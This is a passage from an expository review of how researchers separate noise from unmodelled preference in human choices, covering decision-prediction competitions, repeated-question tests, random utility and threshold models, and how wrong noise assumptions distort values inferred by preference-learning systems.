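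A second competition used 210 pairs for fitting and 60 new ones for testing. Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, report that 20 models competed and the only one without psychological theory came 16th. They scored each model by its *equivalent number of observations*, which is how many people a researcher would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner, which combined theory with machine learning, scored 23.7, and the model without theory scored 15.2.

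Bourgin, Peterson and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive Model Priors for Predicting Human Decisions*, attributed such results to a shortage of data, though an analyst could easily have concluded that the theories had found all the structure and the rest was noise. They collected more than 240,000 judgements on over 13,000 pairs. To get more from small datasets, they also trained a neural network to imitate an existing theory on tens of thousands of computer-generated pairs, then adjusted it using the real answers. The network started close to human behaviour and had to learn only the departures from the theory. Anyone with sixty kidney comparisons per person could try the same approach, starting from a weighted sum.

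In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) had enough data, from 9,831 pairs of gambles, to use neural networks to search whole families of theories for the best theory in each. They then measured how often each of these best theories picked the gamble that most people had chosen.

| Family of theories | Share of pairs predicted correctly |
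|---|---|
| Expected utility (people distort payoffs) | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory (people distort payoffs and probabilities) | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories (the distortions depend on both gambles) | 84.15% |
| No restrictions | 84.81% |

The ranking of theories depended on the amount of data. Cumulative prospect theory beat the original prospect theory with as many pairs as earlier experiments had used, which helps explain why it became the standard, but the original did slightly better with the full dataset.

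The larger finding was that how people value a gamble depends on the gamble next to it. The researchers compared networks that had to value each gamble separately with networks that could consider both at once, and letting the networks consider both brought the biggest improvement. This was mostly because the payoffs in one gamble changed how people treated the payoffs in the other. The usual value function can't express this, because it gives each outcome its own number regardless of the alternative. Anyone who fits such a function will record the effect as noise, even though it recurs whenever the same two gambles appear together.

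Still, the unrestricted network predicted the majority's choice only 3.4 percentage points more often than expected utility theory did, even with data from an experiment more than thirty times the size of any before it. Expected utility theory missed some real detail but already accounted for most of what was predictable.

### Looking for missed detail in fifteen million dilemmas

Knowing that a model misses something doesn't reveal what. The traditional way to find out is to look at the model's worst errors. Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, explain why this often fails. If a simple model predicts the answers, its average squared error splits into two parts:

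squared distance from the answers = squared distance from the true pattern + variance of the noise

Noise can add much more to the squared error than the model's mistakes do. Suppose a person picks patient A with probability 0.73 and the model puts the probability at 0.63. The model's mistake adds 0.01 to the expected squared error on a single answer, while the noise adds 0.73 × 0.27, or about 0.20. An analyst who picks out the largest errors will mostly be looking at answers where the person happened to choose the less likely option.

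To address this, they compare the simple model's predictions with a flexible model's predictions instead of with the answers. This replaces the noise in the answers with the flexible model's errors, which shrink as the data grow. Once those errors are smaller than the noise, the largest disagreements between the two models are the best places to look for a missing feature.

They tried this on 15.2 million answers from the Moral Machine, a website where people decide which group of pedestrians a driverless car should kill. The simple model gave each of twenty kinds of character (a girl, a male executive, a dog) a fixed value, and added penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally. The neural network predicted worse than this model on small samples and better on large ones. The researchers studied where the two disagreed and found that people followed some rules the fixed values couldn't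 reproduce, such as saving humans over animals wherever the car was heading. Adding such rules in four rounds raised the simple model's accuracy from 75.6% to 76.8%, the same as the network's.

Some of the added rules are fine-grained. People were lenient towards children who crossed illegally, but less so if an adult was with them. They also didn't apply the rule of saving humans over animals to criminals. The researchers tested these findings in new experiments. When participants chose between a dog and a person, they saved a criminal 11–28% less often than an adult man, an old man or a homeless man. The leniency towards children mostly held up too, with three of the four predicted differences statistically significant. New participants can't reproduce the noise in an old dataset, so such experiments are good evidence that an effect is real.

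The case the researchers chose to illustrate noise is less convincing. The simple model's largest error was on a dilemma in which a car is heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of the 649 recorded answers, 99.4% chose to kill the humans, compared with only 11–26% in 44 similar dilemmas. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the error comes from noise in the answers, not from a flaw in the model. But if 649 people had answered independently, each with about a 17% chance of killing the humans, the observed share would rarely differ from 17% by more than 3 points. Ordinary noise can't produce 99.4%. A recording fault or one person answering hundreds of times is far more likely.

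The flexible model did not fit this case because it was built on the assumption that similar dilemmas get similar answers. That assumption is sensible here, but it would also hide a genuine preference about one exact combination of features, which makes it awkward for studying whether preferences depend on fine detail. Only new answers to the same dilemma could show whether this case is a fault or a very specific preference.

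Agrawal and colleagues put the upper bound on accuracy at 80.4%, so their final model achieves about 88% of the possible gain over guessing. They computed the bound by testing a lookup table on the same answers used to build it, which makes the bound too high, just as the stability scores in the kidney studies are. A corrected bound would be lower, so the model's share of the possible gain would be more than 88%.

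### Showing the same questions twice

Researchers who study perception use a more direct test called the *double-pass design*. They show a person a series of stimuli, then repeat it exactly. Even features that nobody recorded are the same the second time, so a consistent response to them will recur, but random variation in the responses generally won't.

Suppose a model of someone's kidney choices puts the chance of A at 73% for a large set of pairs, and the person does choose A on 73% of them. If the rest is all noise, the person will give different answers on the second pass 39% of the time. If the person is instead responding to a detail that the model lacks, the answers will never differ. Cases in between follow a simple rule:

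share of the unexplained variation that is noise = observed disagreement / disagreement expected from noise alone

If the answers differ on 10% of the pairs, noise accounts for 10/39, or about a quarter, and missed detail accounts for the other three quarters. The rule works because the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is the variance that noise adds to a yes-or-no answer, and the rate of disagreement is twice that average. The method is useful because it measures missed detail without anyone having to guess what the detail is.

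Wang and colleagues used this idea in the *Horizon Task*, in which a player sees a few payouts from two slot machines and then chooses between them, either once or six times. Players with six choices pick the machine that looks worse more often, which makes sense because they can use what they learn in later choices. Psychologists call part of this behaviour *random exploration*, since it looks as if people deliberately choose more randomly. When people played identical games again, some of the variation in their choices recurred, but a substantial part didn't.

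Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, object that repeating a game controls only what happens inside it. The player's earlier games and gradual changes of strategy will differ the second time. They instead used neural networks to look for missed patterns in data from 1,392 players and about 169,000 games. If the extra variation in long games follows a pattern that the standard logistic model misses, the networks should predict choices in long games nearly as well as in short ones. The table gives their accuracy for the first free choice in each game.

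| Model | Short games | Long games |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, same weights for everyone | 80.7% | 73.2% |
| Networks, without the player's identity | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| Logistic, separate weights for each player | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Networks, with the player's identity | 81.9% | 75.9% |
| Logistic, each player's first game only | 88.1% | 76.7% |
| Networks, each player's first game only | 82.8% | 75.3% |

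Long games stayed harder to predict than short ones in every comparison, and the gap remained when the networks could carry over information from a player's earlier games. Within long games, choices became more predictable as the game neared its end, as one would expect if people explore less when they have less time to use what they learn.

Luo and colleagues suggest that the networks recovered some structure in the long games, because the gap narrowed in two of the comparisons. But for players' first games, the table shows that the networks predicted long games worse than the logistic model did, and the gap narrowed only because they fell even further behind it on short games. With one game per player, the networks probably had too little data, as the early models of risky choice did.

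The title also overstates the evidence. The networks had no information about where players looked, how they fidgeted, or how attentive, aroused or bored they were. Any of these could determine a choice, yet its effect would look like noise in the model, and the researchers say that the remaining gap doesn't establish true randomness. They do show that a more flexible formula for the recorded features won't explain the extra variation. Repeating the games and fitting networks to the answers would be a stronger test than either method alone, because the repeats would also reveal responses to features of the game that the networks couldn't learn.

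### What counts as the same question

Every noise ceiling depends on what the researcher holds fixed. A ceiling calculated for a whole group counts stable differences between people as noise. When Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the Swiss students into three groups by how they had priced five of the lotteries, the lookup table's error fell from 65.58 to 55.45. The two figures come from somewhat different test data, but they suggest that about 15% of the apparent noise was a consistent difference in taste. Prospect theory's error also fell, so it was still 96% complete. A model can therefore be nearly complete relative to one ceiling even when a better description of the people would raise that ceiling considerably.

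The same holds for the options. If people imagine different ages for the children from one week to the next, the ceiling for the kidney table falls, and adding a row for ages would raise it. A model that reaches the ceiling for the eight rows has therefore used those rows well, but people may also care about things the rows leave out. The effects of row order also count as noise if the researcher shuffles the rows each time the table is shown, and as detail otherwise.

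Memory causes the opposite error. Someone who recognises a question may repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent or to save effort. Suppose a person's true ceiling is 0.80, so fresh answers would agree 68% of the time. If they recognise one question in five and copy their earlier answer, agreement rises to 74% and the formula gives a ceiling of 0.85. A model with an accuracy of 0.80 has reached the true ceiling, but it will seem to be missing detail worth 5 percentage points of accuracy.

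Researchers can wait longer before repeating a question, or disguise it, as the studies of kidney choices and sacrificial dilemmas did. But disguising a question changes it slightly, and a long wait gives people time to change their minds.

A passing mood is harder still to classify. Suppose someone chooses A on bad days and B on good days, with equal numbers of each. Repeats within a day always agree, so the ceiling is 100% and the mood looks like a missing feature. Repeats on randomly chosen days agree half the time, so the ceiling is 50% and the mood looks like noise. Keswani and colleagues showed their repeated pairs twice in each session and again in later sessions, which allows both comparisons. Higher agreement within sessions would suggest that something temporary affects the answers, but it could also mean that people remember their answers from earlier in the session.

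## Mathematical models of noisy choice

Repeating a question shows how often a person's answer changes, but not why. Any model of choice therefore needs an assumption about the cause. How good each patient seems to a person may fluctuate, or the person may vary in how much weight they give to each feature. They may also occasionally make mistakes, or they may be entirely consistent while the researcher lacks the data to detect this. Any of these can produce the same 73% in favour of patient A, but they lead to different predictions about the next answer.

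### Noise in the value of each option

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed that an option doesn't seem equally good each time someone considers it. Call the stable values of the two patients u_A and u_B. At each comparison the person experiences each value plus a random error, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and picks the higher total. The gap between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × σ, so

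P(choose A) = Φ((u_A − u_B) / (√2 × σ))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. A model in which each option's value has a systematic part and a random part, and the person picks the higher total, is called a *random utility model*.

The logistic rule is another random utility model. Its errors follow the Gumbel distribution, a slightly lopsided bell shape, and the difference between two Gumbel errors follows the logistic distribution. With the two rules scaled to agree when the value gap is 1, they give these chances of picking the worse patient:

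| Value gap | Logistic rule | Thurstone's rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 26.9% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 6 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

The rules differ noticeably only on obvious choices, where people rarely err. A researcher would need hundreds or thousands of answers to obvious questions to tell the rules apart, and a few accidental clicks could spoil the comparison.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived the logistic rule in 1959 without assuming any errors. He started from an axiom about sets of options. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain it, the chance of picking A from A, B and C must equal the chance of first narrowing the three down to A and B and then picking A from those two. Each option then has a positive strength *v*, and

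P(choose A from A, B and C) = v_A / (v_A + v_B + v_C)

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry model. The odds of choosing A over B are v_A to v_B regardless of which other options are available, a property called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

AI researchers usually write the same rule as *Boltzmann rationality*, after a formula in physics. The probability of a choice is proportional to e raised to β times its expected value, which for two patients gives

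P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_B)))

The *rationality parameter* β sets how reliably a person picks the better option. If A is better by 1, the person picks A 50% of the time with β = 0, 73% with β = 1 and 95% with β = 3. As β grows without limit, the probability of picking the better option approaches 100%.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several justifications for this rule. One is that it has maximum entropy, meaning that it assumes as little as possible beyond certain constraints taken from the observed behaviour. Another is that finding the best option takes effort, and people stop before they are sure. So β in the same formula can describe either the observer's ignorance or the chooser's limited effort. Neither justification covers errors that always go the same way, such as consistently favouring whichever patient appears first, and no value of β reproduces such a bias.

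### Random weights and occasional slips

The randomness may instead lie in how much each feature matters. In the invented example from the first section, each past crime lowers a patient's value by 1 and each life year gained raises it by 0.2. Let the weight of a life year be *w* instead of a fixed 0.2. Patient B has two crimes and would gain five more years than A, so the value gap in A's favour is

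d = 2 − 5w

The patients tie when *w* = 0.4. If *w* is below 0.4 for 73% of people, 73% choose A without anyone making an error. The economist Daniel McFadden writes in Access Magazine that the attributes of the options set a tipping point in the distribution of tastes, and people on either side of it choose differently. Models of this kind have *random parameters*.

A second pair of patients can distinguish random weights from random errors. Suppose B would gain ten more years than A instead of five. The tipping point falls to 0.2. With random weights, anyone who chose B in the original pair has a weight above 0.4, so they must choose B again. Under the logistic rule with *w* fixed at 0.2, the new patients are equal in value, so half the people who chose B before would now choose A.

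The weights may vary between people or within one person. If each person's weights are fixed, people can disagree with each other, but each person gives the same answers every time. If the weights shift with whatever consideration comes to mind, as in the account of constructed preferences, one person's answers will change too. They will tend to change together, so someone preoccupied with life expectancy one day will favour the longer-lived patient in several pairs that day.

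A *tremble* is a random answer that has nothing to do with the options, such as a slip of the mouse. If a person trembles with probability ε and then picks either patient at random, they pick the better one with probability

P(choose the better patient) = 1 − ε/2

This rate is the same for easy and hard questions, which doesn't fit the kidney data. The obvious pairs in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, with at most 1% unusual answers, imply that ε is at most about 2%. Trembles therefore explain no more than one percentage point of the 12–14% on the controversial pairs. They are more useful as an addition to another model:

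P(choose A) = (1 − ε) × (logistic probability) + ε/2

With ε = 2%, a person chooses the worse option in an obvious pair about 1% of the time. Under the logistic rule alone, the probability of this mistake is about 1 in 22,000 when the value gap is 10.

### Two readings of a random utility model

The psychological reading of a random utility model places the randomness inside the chooser. In Thurstone's model, the same two patients seem better or worse to the same person from one occasion to the next.

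The other reading is associated with McFadden and with Manski's *The structure of random utility models* (1977). In this reading, the chooser may be perfectly consistent, and the randomness represents what the observer doesn't know. McFadden (2000) recalls in his Nobel lecture that consumer theory used to be built around one representative consumer, and that economists attributed departures from the theory to errors in the data, not to unobserved factors within or across people. The phrase "within or across" allows both readings, because an unobserved factor within a person could be a passing mood.

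A single set of answers can fit both readings exactly. Suppose someone sees 100 different pairs of patients and chooses who gets a kidney in each, and the recorded features always give A an advantage of 1. The person chooses A in 73 pairs. The split may come from fresh random errors. Or each patient's file may include a photograph that the researcher didn't code, and the person always chooses B when B's photograph shows a small child, which happens in 27 pairs. The researcher then repeats all 100 pairs, photographs included, as in the double-pass design.

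| | Fresh noise | Fixed omitted feature |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses A at the first showing | 73% | 73% |
| Estimated value gap | 1 | 1 |
| Chooses A at the second showing | 73% | 73% |
| Gives the same answer both times | 61% | 100% |

The two columns differ only in the repeated answers, and a few repeats are enough to tell them apart. If each answer has a new, independent error, the chance that ten repeated pairs all get the same answer as before is 0.61 to the power of 10, or less than 1%. Ten matching answers would therefore be strong evidence against pure noise, unless the person remembered their earlier answers.

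Random errors can also last for more than one question. In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) compare a new error for each comparison with an error that stays the same for each option. Suppose patients A, B and C are equally deserving. With new errors, each of the three comparisons is like a separate coin toss, so A beats both others a quarter of the time. Another quarter of the time, the answers form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. If each patient has one lasting error, the answers follow a fixed ranking, so A comes first a third of the time and cycles never occur.

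Benavoli and Azzimonti simulated a person, Alice, who compares room temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees. They gave each temperature one lasting random error, as if drafts in the house had affected her comfort, and generated 80 comparisons. A model that assumed a new error for each comparison treated the effect of the drafts as part of Alice's tastes and understated the uncertainty in its estimates. A model with lasting errors came much closer to the original values in the simulation. The lasting errors would recur if Alice answered again in the same house, so they represent an omitted feature rather than noise.

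### Why choices reveal only a ratio

In Thurstone's formula, choice probabilities depend only on the value gap divided by σ. Doubling both the values and the noise leaves every probability unchanged, so no number of choices can separate the scale of the values from the amount of noise. The Boltzmann formula has the same limitation because it depends only on the product of β and the values.

The ratios between weights don't have this problem. With weights of 1 for a crime and 0.2 for a life year, a crime cancels out five life years, and doubling both weights doesn't change that. But the problem does affect comparisons between people. Suppose another chooser's fitted weights are 0.5 for a crime and 0.1 for a life year. This person makes the same trade-off, but may care half as much about both features or may answer twice as noisily. Researchers often fix the noise at 1 for everyone by convention,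 which attributes the whole difference to how much people care.

Even inferring the sign of β from a person's choices requires an assumption. Multiplying β and the values by −1 leaves their product unchanged, so the same choices could come from a person who usually picks what they value most or from a person with the opposite values who usually picks what they value least. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that preferring simpler models of human decision-making doesn't rule out such implausible explanations.

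Noise also provides information about the strength of a preference. A perfectly consistent person who chooses A over B and B over C reveals only a ranking. Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that any values with the same ranking fit these choices equally well. If the person instead chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, the logistic rule gives gaps in value of 1 and 2. These estimates are valid only if the noise is the same in both comparisons, which it often isn't.

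Response times can separate some of what choices leave mixed together. In the *drift-diffusion model*, a person accumulates evidence while deciding. The evidence drifts towards the better option at an average rate *v* but jitters randomly along the way, and the person answers when it reaches a limit of *a* in favour of either option. With the jitter set to a standard size of 1,

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

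average decision time = (a/v) × (2P − 1)

So the logistic rule appears again, with a value gap of 2*av*. Suppose two people each choose A 73% of the time, but one takes two seconds on average and the other takes eight. The formulas give the quick person a drift of 0.34 and a limit of 1.5, and the slow person a drift of 0.17 and a limit of 2.9. The slow person's preference is half as strong relative to the jitter, but they wait for about twice as much evidence. Choices without response times can't reveal this difference. The strength of preference still has no absolute unit, because the model measures everything relative to the jitter. Researchers also have to subtract the time a person spends reading, which may be most of the total for an eight-row table.

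In this simple version, both answers to a given question take equally long on average. But Boerstler and colleagues found that people spent longer on their unusual answers to the controversial kidney pairs. Perhaps the strength of the evidence varied from one showing to the next, so that people were slower and less predictable on days when the patients seemed closely matched. Or perhaps the people who found a pair hard were slow every time and also gave most of the unusual answers.

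Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour models that give more weight to decisions people make after longer deliberation. But in the drift-diffusion model, a long decision can mean either that the person is careful or that the options are close in value. To tell which, a researcher would have to compare the decision time with how long the same person takes on other questions.

### Hard comparisons and similar options

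The simplest models use one noise level for every question, but *Dissecting the random component of utility* reviews a large body of research on choices and concludes that the noise probably varies between people, within the same person, and between times and places. It probably also depends on the systematic part of the value.

One remedy is to let σ depend on the difficulty of the question, for example on the number of rows in the table. If a longer table doubles the noise, a value gap that led people to choose A 73% of the time will lead them to choose it 62% of the time. Zhu and colleagues found that choices in games were more erratic when the games were complicated. A researcher can test for this effect by comparing how often people reverse their answers to questions that have the same value gap but differ in difficulty.

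The noise in a choice also depends on how similar the options are. Let A⁺ be a patient who has one more life year to gain than patient A but is otherwise identical. Almost everyone would choose A⁺ over A. Suppose someone is evenly split between A and a very different patient, B. Under the logistic rule, A and B have the same value, so this person would choose A⁺ over B as reliably as over A. But adding one year to A is unlikely to make a difficult choice between A and B obvious.

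He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study models that avoid this problem by dividing the value gap by a distance between the options:

P(choose A) = F((u_A − u_B) / D(A, B))

F is a rising curve, such as the logistic curve. The distance D is small for options that are easy to compare, and the distance between two options is never greater than the total distance through a third. Suppose the extra year adds 0.2 to A's value, A⁺ is a distance of 0.05 from A, and both are a distance of 1 from B. With the logistic curve, the person chooses A⁺ over A 98% of the time, but A⁺ over B only 55% of the time.

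He and Natenzon prove that these models have a single testable implication, called *moderate transitivity*. Roughly, if A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, then the rate at which A beats C is at least the lower of those two rates. This holds because the value gap between A and C is the sum of the A–B and B–C gaps, while the distance between A and C is at most the sum of the A–B and B–C distances, so the ratio for A and C is at least the smaller of the other two ratios. The logistic rule requires the rate at which A beats C to be at least the higher of the two rates. In the example, A⁺ would have to beat B at least 98% of the time, so the 55% rate would refute the logistic rule but not He and Natenzon's class of models.

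The class includes a version of Thurstone's model in which similar options share some of their errors. If a person is in a generous mood towards parents, every patient with children benefits, and the mood cancels out when two parents are compared. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the standard deviation of their difference is

σ × √(2 × (1 − ρ))

Take the value gap and noise that give 73% with independent errors. With a correlation of 0.9, the same gap gives 97%.

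Shared errors also change choices among three options. Suppose A and B are equally good, and the researcher adds a near-copy of B. Under Luce's rule, each patient is now chosen a third of the time, so A's share drops from 50% to 33%. If B and its copy share nearly all their errors, A's share stays close to 50% and the other two divide the rest. *Nested logit*, which is also in He and Natenzon's class, gives a similar result by grouping similar options.

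*Elimination by aspects*, proposed by the psychologist Amos Tversky in 1972, also belongs to the class, but its randomness comes from attention. The chooser picks a feature at random, with more important features more likely to be picked, and rejects every option that lacks it. Features that both patients share don't affect the choice. If A's distinctive features have a total importance of 3 and B's a total of 1, the chooser picks A 75% of the time. The chooser always picks A⁺ over A, because A has no feature that A⁺ lacks.

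These models all give each option its own value. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe a more flexible approach, which fits a function q(A, B) to pairs of options and predicts that A will be chosen when q is positive. Such a function can represent cyclic preferences and what Peterson and colleagues found with gambles, where the value of one option depended on the other. But it needs much more data to learn regularities that a value function guarantees.

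### Differences too small to notice

Some differences are too small for a person to notice. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, objected to the standard assumption that indifference is *transitive*, meaning that anyone indifferent between A and B, and between B and C, is also indifferent between A and C. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. In a row of 401 cups, the first has one cube's weight of sugar and each cup after it has a hundredth of a cube more, so the last has five. The person can't taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so they are indifferent between them. If indifference were transitive, they would also be indifferent between the first cup and the last, but they prefer the first.

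Luce's solution is a threshold, δ, called the *just noticeable difference*:

prefer A to B only if u_A > u_B + δ

Suppose the person prefers less sugar and notices only differences of more than a tenth of a cube. They can't tell 1.00 cubes from 1.08, or 1.08 from 1.16, but they prefer 1.00 to 1.16. As with σ, we can infer only the ratio of the value gap to δ from choices.

In the threshold model, a person who may answer "no difference" gives the same answer every time. Answers become random only when the researcher forces a choice between options the person can't tell apart. The person then has to guess, and two guesses on the same pair agree only half the time. Benavoli and Azzimonti model forced choices with Thurstone's smooth curve, in which the chance of a wrong answer falls gradually as the gap between the options widens. In their simulations, a simulated person called Alice compared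 19 pairs of temperatures. With a threshold, she could not distinguish 15 degrees from 19, or 19 from 21. When she was forced to choose, with noise, she got only those two pairs wrong.

An abrupt threshold suits the coffee example, where the limit is the person's ability to taste a difference. It suits the kidney table less well, because anyone can see that 15 life years are more than 10, and the difficulty is deciding what the difference is worth.

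### When neither option is better

A person may see every difference between two options clearly and still be unable to rank them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone choosing between staying in a democracy at the risk of severe poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. They call this a *preferential gap*, meaning that the person prefers neither option but doesn't consider them equally good. They also cite experiments indicating that people have such incomplete preferences.

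Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, represent this with several value functions instead of one. The person prefers A to B only if A is better on all of them:

u₁(A) > u₁(B), u₂(A) > u₂(B), and so on

In one invented example, an option that scores 9.47 on one scale and 3.05 on the other beats an option that scores 7.25 and 1.79. But it is incomparable with an option that scores 9.10 and 8.88, which is slightly worse on the first scale and much better on the second.

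This rule would be far too strict if each feature in the kidney table had its own scale. If each of the eight features is equally likely to favour either patient, one patient wins on all eight less than 1% of the time, so nearly every pair would be incomparable. Yet people answered most consistently on pairs where seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, so they were willing to trade features off. The model is more plausible with two or three broad scales, such as fairness and benefit, that each combine several features.

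Improving one of the options helps distinguish incomparability from a threshold. Suppose a person can't choose between A and B, and a researcher improves A twice, each time just enough for the person to notice. Under Luce's model, the twice-improved A is more than 2δ better than the original. The original was at most δ worse than B, so the twice-improved A must be noticeably better than B. If A and B are incomparable, the person may still be unable to choose, even though they prefer each new version of A to the last. A longer look at the patients might also lower a person's threshold, but it wouldn't provide an exchange rate between fairness and benefit.

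Standard surveys hide the distinction by requiring an answer. Benavoli and colleagues make the same point about the comparisons used to train chatbots, where annotators have to choose even if they find the two answers incomparable. An annotator who picks at random in these cases will sometimes reverse the choice later and appear less rational than they are. One who follows a habit, such as choosing the longer answer, will instead appear to have a stable preference for length. Separate buttons for "about the same" and "I can't compare these" would let annotators report which applies.

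### The models side by side

The predictions below concern one person who sees the same question again, doesn't remember it and has to choose.

| Model | Source of the randomness | Prediction for repeated questions | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thurstone | How good each option seems fluctuates | More changes when values are close | Judgements with many small, independent influences |
| Logistic (Luce, Bradley-Terry, Boltzmann) | Fluctuating values, limited effort or the observer's ignorance | With fresh noise, more changes when values are close | Options that are about equally easy to compare, with no near-copies |
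| Fixed omitted feature | The observer lacks a feature | No changes | The chooser sees more than the researcher recorded |
| Random weights, fixed for each person | Tastes differ between people | No changes | Pooled answers from people with different values |
| Random weights, redrawn over time | Attention moves between features | Changes that go together on related questions | Preferences that people construct as they answer |
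| Tremble | Slips unrelated to the options | The same low rate of change on every question | Rare mistakes on obvious questions |
| Distance between options (He and Natenzon) | Noise depends on how hard the options are to compare | For the same value gap, more changes when the options are less alike | Some options share most of their features |
| Threshold | Guesses about differences too small to notice | Half the answers match below the threshold, and all match above it | Fine differences in taste, sound or quantity |
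| Incomparable options | Arbitrary picks when values conflict | Changes that can persist after one option clearly improves | Serious conflicts with no agreed exchange rate |

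## What a wrong noise model does to the values that are learned

Analysts rarely know which noise model describes the people they study, so most fitted value models depend on a noise assumption that is at least partly wrong. The resulting errors range from weights that are all slightly too small to a value function that is the exact opposite of the right one.

### Weights that shrink together

The mildest mistake is to leave out a feature that is unrelated to the recorded ones. Suppose someone chooses between kidney patients by the logistic rule, and each patient's file includes a photograph that the researcher didn't code. The photographs change the value gap between two patients by an amount that follows a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the researcher fits the logistic rule without the photographs, every weight comes out multiplied by about

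1 / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

| σ | Weights multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.39 |

The logistic rule assumes an error with a fixed spread, but the photographs widen the real spread. Only the ratio of values to noise can be estimated from choices, so the extra noise makes the fitted weights smaller. The constant 0.346 makes the logistic curve match a bell curve closely.

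The chooser in the earlier example subtracts 1 for each past crime and adds 0.2 for each life year gained. With σ = 2, the fitted weights are about 0.65 and 0.13. One crime still cancels out five life years, so the model ranks patients correctly on these two features. For a pair with a true gap of 1, the model predicts that the chooser will pick A 66% of the time. That is right on average over many photographs, but when the two photographs are equally appealing, the chooser picks A 73% of the time.

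A wrong noise model distorts comparisons between people more. Someone who responds strongly to photographs will seem to care less about crimes and life years than someone who ignores photographs, even if their weights on crimes and life years are identical.

The ratios also change if the omitted feature is correlated with a recorded one. Suppose the chooser also favours patients with young children, and patients who would gain more life years tend to have younger children. Each extra life year then comes with, on average, another 0.3 of value that is due to the children. If the rest of the children's effect has σ = 2, the fitted weight for a life year is (0.2 + 0.3) × 0.65, about 0.32, while the weight for a crime is still 0.65. One crime now seems to cancel out only two life years. The model will predict well for patients like those in the data, but badly for a childless patient with many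 years to gain.

Researchers can prevent some of this by varying the rows of the table independently, but they can't control what participants infer from the rows. If someone reads work hours as a sign of quality of life, as one kidney interviewee did, the weight fitted to work hours will also include the value they place on quality of life. That weight will mislead for any patient whose quality of life differs from what the participant inferred.

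### When the same choices fit opposite values

In those examples, the analyst knew roughly how the person turned values into choices. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann considered what an observer can learn without knowing that. They modelled a person as a set of values and a *planner*, which turns those values into behaviour. A planner can be rational, noisy, biased or perverse. The observer sees only the behaviour that the values and planner produce together.

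Many pairs of values and planner produce exactly the same behaviour. A chooser who gives kidneys to patients with dependents may value dependents and plan well. They may instead want patients with dependents to go without, and have a planner that always picks the option they value least. Or they may value nothing and have a planner that favours patients with dependents. More observations can't rule out any of these pairs, because all three make the same prediction for every choice.

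Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second and third explanations, which people normally reject as absurd. A program that describes the reversed pair needs only two more minus signs than one that describes the sensible pair, so it is hardly more complicated. An explanation with no values can even be simpler than the true one, because it doesn't have to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make.

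The problem would nearly disappear if people were rational apart from a little noise, because noise averages out. Bias remains after averaging. Suppose people value a keyboard at $25 on average, with noise that has a standard deviation of $5. If a researcher first asks them for the last two digits of their social security number, their valuation becomes three quarters of $25 plus a quarter of that number, plus the same noise. These numbers average about 50, so the average valuation rises to about $31. Psychologists call this effect *anchoring*.

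An analyst who assumes a fixed value of $25 and plain noise would expect the average of 100 answers to be within about a dollar of $25, so the data soon rule that model out. Two explanations remain. Either people value the keyboard at $25 and have a planner with an anchoring bias, or they have an ordinary noisy planner and really value keyboards more after thinking of a high number. The two explanations fit the data equally well and are about equally complicated. The analyst could penalise complicated values more heavily than complicated biases, which would give the sensible answer here. But an analyst who followed the same rule elsewhere would dismiss a person's intricate tastes in food or music as bias.

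An analyst could likewise attribute the effect of row order in the kidney survey either to the person's values or to their planner.

### What else an analyst can use

The proof uses only behaviour and assumes nothing about the planner. In practice, researchers can assume that people usually pick the better option when the choice is easy, which rules out the reversed planner. They can also ask people what they want and whether they regard a particular answer as a mistake, but interpreting these reports requires an assumption about how people turn values into reports. Such assumptions are often reasonable, but they can't be inferred from the behaviour alone.

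Researchers can get another kind of evidence by giving people a goal. If they tell participants that red squares in a game are worth five points and blue squares are worth one, any departure from the best play comes from the planner. They can measure the planner in the game and use that measurement to interpret choices where the values are unknown. This works only if people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own values as when pursuing points.

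Researchers also have no access to real people's values, so they can't check an estimate against them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) give this as a reason for using simulated people, whose values the researchers set.

### Biased people treated as noisy ones

Chan and colleagues built 20 small random worlds, each with ten states and two actions. A simulated person moved around to collect rewards, and a simulated robot watched up to 30 moves and estimated the probability of each of 64 possible reward functions. Some of the simulated people planned only a few steps ahead, some overestimated the chance of good outcomes or their control over events, some were loss-averse, and some were simply noisy.

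When the robot treated people with these different defects as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had watched nothing and kept its initial beliefs. The mismatch between the person and the robot's model did far more damage than which defect the person had. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because a larger one is too many steps away for them to consider. A robot that assumes noise but no short-sightedness infers that the far reward can't be much better than the near one.

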